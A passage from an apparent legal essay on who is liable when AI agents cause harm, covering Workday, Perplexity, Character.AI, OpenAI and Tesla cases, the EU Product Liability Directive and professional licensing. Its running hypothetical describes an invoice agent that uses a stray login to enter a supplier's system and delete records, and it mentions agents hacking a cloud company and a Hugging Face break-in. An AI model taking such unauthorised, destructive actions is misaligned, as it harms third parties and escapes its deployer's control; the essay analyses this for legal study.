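*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a software vendor, rather than its software, can be an employer's agent. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's tools for screening job applicants discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Workday was not the employer, but the federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, as Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* explains.

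In July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, allowed part of the case to proceed. On her reading, a company can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated traditional employer functions to it. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) reports that the functions allegedly delegated to Workday included rejecting candidates. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those alleging disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group regardless of intent.

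The legal agent on this theory is Workday. It is a company, so it can agree to act for employers, owe duties and pay damages, and it uses its software to do the delegated work. Frankfurt Kurnit's summary blurs the distinction between the company and its software, because it describes Workday's tools as something that could themselves be the employer's agent. The statutes make Workday liable in its own right, so its liability is not vicarious.

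Nobody has yet proved discrimination in the Workday case. In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to go ahead as a group action, which more than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims against Workday, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to break up the group and to refuse class treatment of the other claims. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that a hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

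Workday argues that a court could determine only job by job whether it was acting as an agent, because each customer switches on and configures the tools and recruiters decide whom to reject. If Lin agrees, the 2024 ruling will remain good law for individual applicants but will be much less of a threat to vendors.

The ruling does little to help the supplier in the invented case. The software company may have taken over a function that the car-hire firm's staff used to perform, but the supplier cannot rely on a statute that extends liability to "any agent". If the software company was careless, the supplier can sue it directly. The car-hire firm would probably not be vicariously liable for that carelessness, because a software vendor looks like an independent contractor.

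### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

A second American case concerns who is acting when an AI agent enters someone else's computer system. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. The assistant sends screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In March 2026 a trial judge issued an injunction, finding that the assistant probably had the customers' permission but not Amazon's.

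The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the injunction on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Smith (2026) wrote for the panel that the statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, which means a person, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On the evidence so far, the customer had accessed Amazon with the assistant's help, and Perplexity had not accessed it. The panel was also reluctant to read a criminal statute in a way that might make ordinary shoppers criminals.

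The decision leaves open whether a customer's permission is enough to let an AI agent onto a platform. The panel found that Perplexity probably did not access Amazon, so it did not need to decide whether Perplexity was authorised. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same court had held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook through its users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. Smith distinguished that decision without overruling it, and added that Amazon could still restrict AI agents through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the trial court.

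Smith expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what its assistant does. But if, as Smith reasoned, only a person can access a computer, the invoice agent did not break the hacking statute. The car-hire firm was the agent's user, but nobody there meant to enter the supplier's system, whereas Amazon's customers had told Perplexity's assistant to visit Amazon. Because the statute requires intentional access, the supplier would probably have no one to sue under it.

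### Vicarious liability by analogy

Lior wants courts to apply vicarious liability to AI without making it a legal person. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021) considers several analogies for AI, including products and animals, and argues that a legal agent fits best. Someone puts the AI to work, benefits from it and has some control over it, much as an employer does with staff. That person should therefore pay for the harm it causes in the course of its work, however careful they were.

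The analogy is attractive partly because the supplier would not need to look inside the model or show what better training would have achieved. The deployer also decides how much work to give the agent and can insure against the cost, which are standard reasons for making employers pay for their employees' torts.

The main objection is that vicarious liability requires a wrong by the subordinate. The Restatement rule covers "torts committed by employees", and only someone who owes legal duties can commit a tort. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) observe in *Operational Agency* that AI owes no duties and cannot be a defendant. On a strict reading, then, an AI agent commits no tort for which its deployer could be vicariously liable.

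The requirement that the employee has committed a tort limits what employers have to pay for. If a careful delivery driver hits a child who runs into the road, the driver has committed no tort and the employer owes nothing. Without some standard for the AI's conduct, a deployer would be liable for all the harm its agent caused, including harm that a blameless employee might have caused. That would put deployers in a worse position than employers, which the analogy to employment does not justify.

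One test is whether a human employee who did the same thing would have committed a tort. This works well for serious misconduct, such as using another company's login without permission and deleting its records. It works less well when no human could have done what the agent did, such as handling thousands of invoices in a minute, or when human and machine errors differ. Mukherjee and Chang suggest other evidence that courts could use, such as an AI system's pursuit of a goal as a stand-in for intent and its safety features as a stand-in for care. But they want judges to use this evidence to trace the fault of the people behind the system, so their framework would not by itself make a careful deployer liable.

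Roman law offers some support for Lior, because it shows that a legal system can attach liability to the acts of a non-person. Mukherjee and Chang point out that it did not regard slaves as persons, yet it made masters liable for their slaves' business dealings. If a master had given a slave a fund to manage, creditors could generally recover up to the fund's value, and if the master had ordered the transaction, they could recover the full debt. However, those rules mainly concerned commercial debts. Modern courts already hold people to contracts that their software makes, and the gap Lior wants to fill is in tort.

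Gabison and Xian describe two other claims borrowed from employment law. A principal can be liable for negligent selection, which means choosing a legal agent without due care, or for negligent supervision. When an AI agent picks other AI agents to do parts of a job, they think negligent supervision is the more likely claim. Both claims require the principal to be at fault, so a deployer that chose and monitored its agent carefully would not be liable under either.

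### Was the deletion within the scope of the task?

Since the invoice agent is not a legal agent, the question of scope does not formally arise under present American law. The supplier cannot hold the car-hire firm vicariously liable, and the firm cannot defend itself by arguing that its software acted outside the scope of its role. The supplier must rely on its negligence claim.

If a court adopted Lior's analogy, the deletion should count as within scope. The firm had assigned the agent to settle invoices, and the agent entered the supplier's system when it got stuck on one. It had no authority to do so, but the bus driver in *Limpus* also acted without authority, and nothing in the facts suggests that the agent had a separate purpose, as the Morrisons auditor did. The firm's best reply is that paying invoices and deleting another company's records are different kinds of work. That would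 be more convincing if the agent had done something unrelated to the invoice, such as mining cryptocurrency on the firm's computers.

The choice of rule matters most if all three companies had taken reasonable care. Under present law, the supplier would then bear its own loss. Under Lior's approach, the car-hire firm would pay, and it could try to recover the money from the software company under their contract. The supplier would still have no vicarious claim against the developer, because the developer did not put the agent to work. To make the developer pay without proving carelessness, the supplier would have to show that the agent was a defective product.

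## When does an AI agent count as a defective product?

A claimant does not need to have bought a product to sue its maker. In *West v. Caterpillar Tractor* (1976), the Florida Supreme Court let foreseeable bystanders sue over defective products, and the supplier in the invented case is in a similar position. The supplier could sue the software company as the maker of the agent, and perhaps the developer as the maker of the agent's main component. The car-hire firm falls outside these rules because it only used the agent.

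The supplier would have to show that the agent is a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused a kind of loss the rules cover.

### The three kinds of defect

Epstein Becker Green explains in an April 2026 article on AI that American law recognises defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, such as a bottle that leaves the factory cracked. It has a design defect if it is unreasonably dangerous even when built as intended. It has a warning defect if the maker did not adequately disclose a risk that the maker knew or should have known about.

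Liability is strictest for manufacturing defects. If one bottle in 1,000 has a crack, the bottler pays for the injuries however good its inspections were. The invoice agent also failed in one test run in 1,000, but that is probably not a manufacturing defect. The cracked bottle differs from the other 999, whereas every run of the agent uses the same model, which occasionally fails this way. The supplier could argue that the developer's own rules for the model are its intended design, and that a model that breaks them has departed from that design. A court would probably reject this argument because it would make almost any software bug a manufacturing defect. The supplier would have a stronger case if a technician had loaded a corrupted copy of the model or left a safety filter out of one customer's installation.

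The supplier could bring a warning claim even though it would never have seen the warning. It could argue that a proper warning to the software company would have led that company to add an approval step, which would have saved the records. The claim would fail against a developer that had disclosed its test results. It also depends on what the developer knew or should have known, which makes it very close to a negligence claim.

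### Two tests for a defective design

The supplier's main claim would therefore be about design. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, a court weighs the design's dangers against its benefits. The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on product liability favours a version of the risk-utility test in which the claimant must usually show a reasonable alternative design, meaning a change that would have reduced the risk at acceptable cost. States differ in which test they use.

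California allows both the consumer expectations test and the risk-benefit test. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), its Supreme Court held that once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the same court limited the consumer expectations test to cases that people can judge from everyday experience, such as a car exploding at a stop light. The test doesn't cover how a wheel should behave in a particular kind of collision, because ordinary drivers don't know what to expect.

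The consumer expectations test could greatly help the supplier. Few people know how a language model works, but most would expect software that pays invoices not to break into a supplier's computers and delete things. If a court accepted this, the supplier would not have to say what anyone should have done differently. The developer would argue that ordinary people cannot yet judge how such new software should behave. Expectations may also fall as people read more reports of agents misbehaving, and the test would then protect people less as the harm became more common.

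### Alternative designs for a trained model

To show that an AI agent could have been designed more safely, a claimant has to propose a change to the model's training or to the software around it, because nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line. In a case about a car, the claimant's expert can draw a safer fuel tank.

| Alternative design | Effect in the invented case | Likely objection |
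|---|---|---|
| More training against unauthorised access | The agent would use a stray login less often | The model may refuse legitimate work or get worse at something else |
| Narrower permissions | The agent could not open the old file | Some invoices need information from old files |
| A confirmation step | An employee would see the request before the agent used the login | Busy employees approve requests without reading them |

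The confirmation step is the easiest of these to prove, because an expert can add one to a copy of the agent, repeat the tests and count the failures. Few claimants can retrain a large model, and one who did would have to show that the new version was safer overall. A rival's model that did the same work equally well and failed less often would be good evidence that a safer model was possible.

A safeguard can save far more than it costs. Under the more cautious of the earlier assumptions, the invoice agent's failures cost an average of $20 per run. A confirmation step that stopped nine in ten failures would save $18 per run. If the agent had to ask for confirmation once in 50 runs, and each request took up $5 of an employee's time, the step would cost 10 cents per run.

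The risk-utility test is almost the same calculation as Learned Hand's test for negligence. A maker that has taken every precaution worth its cost wins even if its product did harm, so liability for design is strict mostly in name. Epstein Becker Green accepts that a design claim can depend on whether the companies behaved unreasonably. Suing over the product would still help the supplier, because it would not have to identify who at the company made a bad decision, and in California the maker would have to justify the design. But under the Restatement, a claimant who cannot name a better design will usually lose, much as Mark Walters lost to OpenAI because he lacked evidence of what a careful publisher would have done.

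### Product or service?

If the agent is a service, an injured person must prove that the supplier was negligent. The 1998 Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, also count if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. A program that someone downloads and installs is fairly close to a tangible product. An agent that runs on its provider's servers for a monthly fee looks more like a service, although Florida's courts have applied strict liability to businesses that lease out products as well as those that sell them.

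UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* lists three reasons why AI fits product law badly. Its workings are opaque, it can change after release, and several companies contribute to it. These features are likely to make it hard to prove a defect and find the right defendant, but they don't show that AI is not a product, because modern cars have all three to some degree and are still products. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would settle the question by classifying AI systems as products.

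Courts have been more concerned about speech. They generally refuse to treat ideas and information as products, so a mother who blamed a video game for the stabbing of her son lost her case in *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002). In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), however, a Florida trial court treated the Lyft app as a product. A Lyft driver had hit the claimant, who argued that the app had distracted the driver. That claim did not depend on any idea the app expressed.

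The law firm Epstein Becker Green considers *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms* a watershed. In March 2026, a California jury in the case found for a young woman who blamed her depression on social media features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. But the firm also describes the case as one of negligent design, so the verdict is better evidence that jurors will judge how a company designed its software than that strict liability applies to software.

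### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known ruling on AI as a product came from a case about the chatbot app Character.AI. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to the app's fictional characters and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its founders and Google.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let the product liability claims go ahead. The judge held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia objected both to the app's content, citing sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and to its design. She alleged that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material,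 and had its characters imitate human mannerisms. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but the judge was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech.

A chatbot's design is hard to separate from its content, because some design choice lies behind everything it produces. The distinction is easier to make for an agent. The invoice agent harmed the supplier by deleting records, which conveyed no idea or message.

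*Garcia* is still weak authority. The judge had to assume the allegations were true, and the parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeal court reviewed the ruling. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warned soon after the decision that early wins like this might give claimants false hope.

### The suits against OpenAI

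Twelve suits against OpenAI, which a California court consolidated in San Francisco in February 2026, may produce a more authoritative answer. The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about self-harm (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In one suit, the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, relies on the consumer expectations test, arguing that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026).

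The coordinated cases are still at an early stage. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the claimants' lead lawyers in August. Microsoft is also a defendant.

Other suits are proceeding separately. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a case over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling was about overlap with a similar state case, so it does not indicate whether ChatGPT was defective. In September OpenAI asked a Florida court to throw out a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argued it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn.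 Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, announced three more suits in October, and another claimant sued in November over an alleged murder plot. No verdict has been reported in any of these cases.

The families' claims matter for agents because a court may have to decide whether the behaviour a model learns in training is part of its design. If it is, the supplier could argue that the invoice agent was defective because of its training as well as its missing approval step. The supplier would still face limits on recovering financial loss, which do not affect the families because their claims are for death and illness.

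### *Benavides v. Tesla*

When a human is supposed to supervise a machine and both fail, a jury may have to divide the blame. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked SUV and two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

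McGee had been careless. The claimants argued that Tesla was also to blame, because it let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, as Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports.

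Tesla's appeal is pending. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) summarises a brief in which business groups argue that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt non-standard features. That would trouble a court less if it thought, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, that an industry's standards can lag behind what is reasonable. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) sets out a different objection, that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the driver was mainly at fault. A company with a third of the blame can still deserve punishment for its conduct, but the punitive award looks vulnerable because it is nearly five times Tesla's share of the losses. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to cut the award to three times that share, or about $128 million, if it does not overturn the verdict,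 according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

If the verdict survives, companies that sell AI agents should not assume that a human supervisor will be blamed instead of them. For example, a software company might add a confirmation step that interrupts staff so often that they approve everything. The careless employee would resemble McGee, but a jury could still find that the company should have designed the step better.

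The percentages also affect who bears the risk that a defendant is insolvent. In Florida, each defendant generally pays only its own share. If a jury there put half the blame for the deleted records on the car-hire firm and the firm was insolvent, the supplier would be unable to collect half its damages.

### The European Directive

The European Union has settled the product question by legislation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes software a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and its preamble treats AI system providers as manufacturers. The Directive covers products that reach the EU market, or that a business first puts into service there, after 9 December 2026. (A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have eased fault-based claims, but the European Commission withdrew it.)

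A deployer is not normally a manufacturer, but it counts as one if it develops the product for its own use. The car-hire firm would therefore take on a manufacturer's liability if it had built the invoice agent itself.

Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judge this by what the public at large is entitled to expect, and the claimant does not have to show an alternative design. Widespread knowledge that agents misbehave should weaken a claim less than it would under the American consumer expectations test, because people may be entitled to more safety than they have learned to expect. A manufacturer also cannot make a defective product safe by listing everything that might go wrong.

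Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. The Directive's preamble says that a company that designs a product capable of "unexpected behaviour" should still be liable for any harm that results. The preamble guides judges but, unlike the articles, does not bind them. Still, a developer would find it hard to defend itself in a European court by arguing that nobody was at fault for its agent's surprising behaviour, because liability under the Directive does not depend on fault.

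### Updates and older models

A manufacturer can ordinarily escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The Directive removes this defence where the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. Control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, which for a model in the cloud means as long as it is available. However, releasing a better version later does not by itself make the old one defective.

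Models already on the market by the deadline remain under the old Directive of 1985, which left unclear whether software was a product. A later "substantial modification" can bring one of them under the new rules. Unless product safety law sets another threshold, a change qualifies only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. An update that lets a chatbot make payments might qualify, but a routine bug fix would not.

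### Disclosure and presumptions

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Someone who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which might include test results and logs. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and judges can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may see a document.

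A court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence, if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. Once the claimant establishes a defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage if such a defect typically causes that kind of damage.

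For AI, the most useful presumption covers technically complex cases. If proving a defect or its effect would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely. Under the preamble, a claimant can establish that difficulty without explaining how the AI system works. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, but may have to explain behaviour that it does not fully understand.

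### The development-risk defence

A manufacturer is not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a developer cannot use this defence just because it did not run tests that others know how to run. Knowledge gained after release also counts while the developer can still update the model. If researchers find a new way to expose a dangerous behaviour during that time, the developer can no longer rely on the defence for harm that follows.

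The invoice agent's developer could not use the defence, because its own tests had revealed the failure. It might work for a type of behaviour that no available test could have exposed. The Directive lets member states keep existing laws that exclude the defence and, within limits, adopt new ones for particular kinds of product.

If several manufacturers are liable, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them. A third party's carelessness does not reduce what a manufacturer owes, although the victim's own carelessness can. On the jury's figures in *Benavides*, a manufacturer liable under these rules would have owed the victims all $129 million and could then have tried to recover McGee's share under national law.

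### National laws

Member states must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and not all of them are ready. In June, only about a third had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's parliament passed its law in the second week of October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new rules will cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. Austria's consultation on its draft closed on 12 November, but by 4 December the government had still not put a bill before parliament, Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

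Delay matters because a claimant generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If Austria misses the deadline, its courts will have to interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can. Someone who still goes uncompensated might be able to sue the state for the delay.

### Was the invoice agent defective?

Under American law, the supplier has a good argument that the agent's design was defective. The software company could have added the confirmation step cheaply, and it would probably have saved the records. If a court accepted that the agent is a product, the supplier should win on this point. But the rule against recovering purely financial loss also applies in product liability, so the supplier would also have to persuade the court that the deleted records were its property. A supplier that could prove all this would probably have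 won in negligence too.

The developer is harder to hold liable because it provided a general-purpose model and can argue that the defect lay in how the software company used that model. The supplier would need evidence that different training would have made the model safer without making it much less useful.

Product liability helps the supplier most if all three companies were careful and nobody can identify a better design. The supplier would then lose in negligence and under the Restatement. It could still win in a state that applied the consumer expectations test to the agent, because people do not expect invoice software to break into other companies' systems. No American court has yet found an AI agent defective under that test.

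In the European Union, the supplier's claim under the Directive would fail however dangerous the agent was, because the Directive compensates only natural persons and the supplier is a company. A self-employed supplier's claim would also fail, because the Directive excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the data also has a private use. It covers lost business only if the loss results from an injury or from damage to property or data within its scope. The supplier would have to rely on contract or national negligence law.

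If the agent had instead deleted a private customer's family photographs, the customer could claim the cost of restoring them, unless a free backup existed. The people whose documents leaked when Alice's assistant hacked the cloud company could not use the Directive to claim for the leak, because it covers the destruction of data but leaves leaks to data protection law. The cloud company could not claim for its downtime either. The Directive gives claimants generous help with proof, but it excludes much of the harm that office agents are most likely to do.

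## How have medicine and law regulated automated judgement?

Doctors and lawyers already use software to suggest diagnoses and draft legal arguments. Their regulators hold the licensed person who uses the software responsible for the result, so they have rarely had to ask whether it is a legal agent or a defective product. This approach works only if a licensed person is involved and can tell good output from bad.

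### How a licence assigns responsibility

When a state licenses a profession, it forbids anyone without a licence to practise it. In return, licence holders take on personal duties. They must stay competent, supervise their assistants and answer to a board that can suspend them even if nobody has yet suffered a loss. Clients can also sue for malpractice, which is usually negligence judged by the standard of a reasonably competent member of the profession.

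Professionals can delegate work, but they remain responsible for it. The American Bar Association, whose model rules most states follow, applied this principle to AI in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. Lawyers need not be experts in AI, but they must understand what a tool can and cannot do. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task, and they cannot leave work that requires their own judgement to software. They need a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from its users' inputs. They may bill for the time they spend reviewing a draft but not for the hours the tool saved.

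The opinion is only advisory, but judges can enforce much the same duty against whoever signs a court filing. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several cases. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without checking them. The judge jointly fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Schwartz had mistaken ChatGPT for a kind of search engine, but the judge did not excuse either lawyer on that ground.

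Many others have made the same mistake. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions in which a party relied on material that AI had made up. It held about 712 decisions in December 2025, some 90 per cent of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). The database counts decisions rather than sanctions, and some involve people who had no lawyer. The threat of sanctions has not ended the problem, but we can't infer from the count whether lawyers have become more careless, because it also rises when more people use AI or judges get better at spotting fakes.

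Answers from specialist tools still need checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research systems built to draw on real documents gave false answers 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

### Doctors and diagnostic software

A doctor who follows a bad recommendation from software is liable if a reasonably competent doctor would have noticed the mistake. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some of this software as a medical device.

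In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart traces. It must also give its recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the basis for them, and so need not rely mainly on the software. A program that warns a doctor about a drug interaction and shows the evidence can qualify. Programs that read X-rays or advise patients directly cannot, so their makers may need the FDA's permission to sell them.

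The law sensibly relies on the professional when they can check the software's reasoning. When they can't, the regulator may have to examine the software before anyone uses it.

### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

Chatbots now give legal and medical advice to people who have no professional to check it. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) accuses OpenAI in a Chicago federal court of practising law without a licence, interfering with a contract and helping a user abuse the legal process.

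The user, Graciela Dela Torre, settled a disability claim in January 2024. A year later her lawyer told her that she had signed away the right to reopen it. According to the allegations described in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026), she uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer had "gaslit" her, and ChatGPT agreed. She then allegedly dismissed her lawyers and used the chatbot to produce more than 60 filings in two lawsuits, and one filing cited an invented case. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports that Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

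OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit in May 2026, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge or intent that the other claims require. Nippon replies that the defendant is OpenAI, and that OpenAI is responsible for its tool. It also alleges that OpenAI knew about the chats through its monitoring. Nippon has pointed the court to OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in, which describes the company's agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. The case was still pending on 9 October.

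OpenAI's point about intent is a good defence against the interference claim, unless Nippon can prove that someone at OpenAI knew about the settlement. It is weaker against the licensing claim, because people who give legal advice without a licence usually can't defend themselves by saying they meant no harm. But Nippon has made that claim harder to win. Illinois passed a law in 1917 against corporations providing legal services, but Kalish notes that Nippon sued under an older statute written for unlicensed individuals.

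There is also some doubt about whom the licence is meant to protect. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court described the older statute as protecting litigants from the "ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Nippon was Dela Torre's opponent, so nobody gave it bad advice. It lost the protection of facing a lawyer, who would risk sanctions for filing hopeless motions. The claimant in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* is closer to the person that licensing laws are meant to protect. He says that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

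A win for Nippon could push developers to make chatbots refuse legal work. That would hurt the many people who cannot afford a lawyer. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18 per cent of filings by people representing themselves.

### Illinois and Utah

An Illinois law that took effect in August 2025 allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They can use AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling and, with some conditions, for notes. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. The law clearly covers a company that advertises an AI therapist, but its effect on general chatbots, which people also confide in, is less certain.

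Utah, by contrast, has let an AI system do part of a doctor's job. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes a pilot in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew routine prescriptions (*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). A chatbot asks patients about their medical history and looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It can then send the renewal to a pharmacy or transfer the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors. The pilot covers 190 common drugs but not painkillers, ADHD drugs or injections, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

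Doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each category of drug. After that the AI can work alone, and the company will check a random 10 per cent of cases, Fortune (2026) reports. Before the launch, Doctronic said its system matched doctors' decisions 99.2 per cent of the time. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations.

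At those rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests, and doctors would disagree with about 65 of them. Once the AI worked alone, a 10 per cent sample would catch six or seven of those 65. Many of the disagreements may be harmless, and these rates come from a small sample. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, who had some reason to be generous. The state has begun an independent review.

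Nobody knows who would be liable for a bad prescription renewal by an AI. The Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that a doctor who signs a prescription is normally legally responsible for it, but courts have not decided whether the company behind an AI would be too. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance covering its AI, yet its terms of service disclaim liability for the system. Courts would seldom enforce such a disclaimer by a doctor. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a waiver that a hospital had made a patient sign, and many American courts take a similar view. A patient harmed in Utah could ask a court to treat Doctronic's terms the same way.

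Utah could have made it a condition of the pilot that Doctronic accept the liability of a signing doctor, which would have replaced the duty the state was removing. Utah's medical licensing officials might have suggested this, but they say the pilot blindsided them, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026).

### The RISE Act

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced a bill that would keep responsibility with the professional and take most of it away from the developer. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) would give developers immunity from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. The professional must hold a licence and exercise independent judgement. Her bill defines developers broadly enough to include a system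 provider that sells an agent under its own name.

To qualify, a developer would have to publish two documents and keep them current. The first is a model card, which describes the product's training data, test results and limitations. The second is a model specification, which contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including the hidden prompt it receives before a user types anything, any guiding document used in training, and the guidance for human raters. The developer could redact trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to tell professionals about the known ways the product fails.

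A reckless developer would get no immunity. A developer could also lose its immunity if it took more than 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure, and the delay caused harm. The bill would still allow claims for fraud and claims over use outside professional work. It would therefore not protect OpenAI in the Nippon case, because Dela Torre used ChatGPT directly rather than through a professional.

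Lummis argues that responsibility should stay with professionals because they already have a duty to understand their tools and stand behind their advice. Disclosure is supposed to help them choose well, according to *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025). American law treats prescription drugs similarly, since a drug maker can generally meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. But the drug rule covers only warnings, and the FDA has usually approved the drug. The RISE Act would also protect a developer that disclosed a dangerous flaw and carelessly failed to fix it. That developer might face some pressure if professionals stopped buying the product, but not from lawsuits.

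### Can professionals check what they sign?

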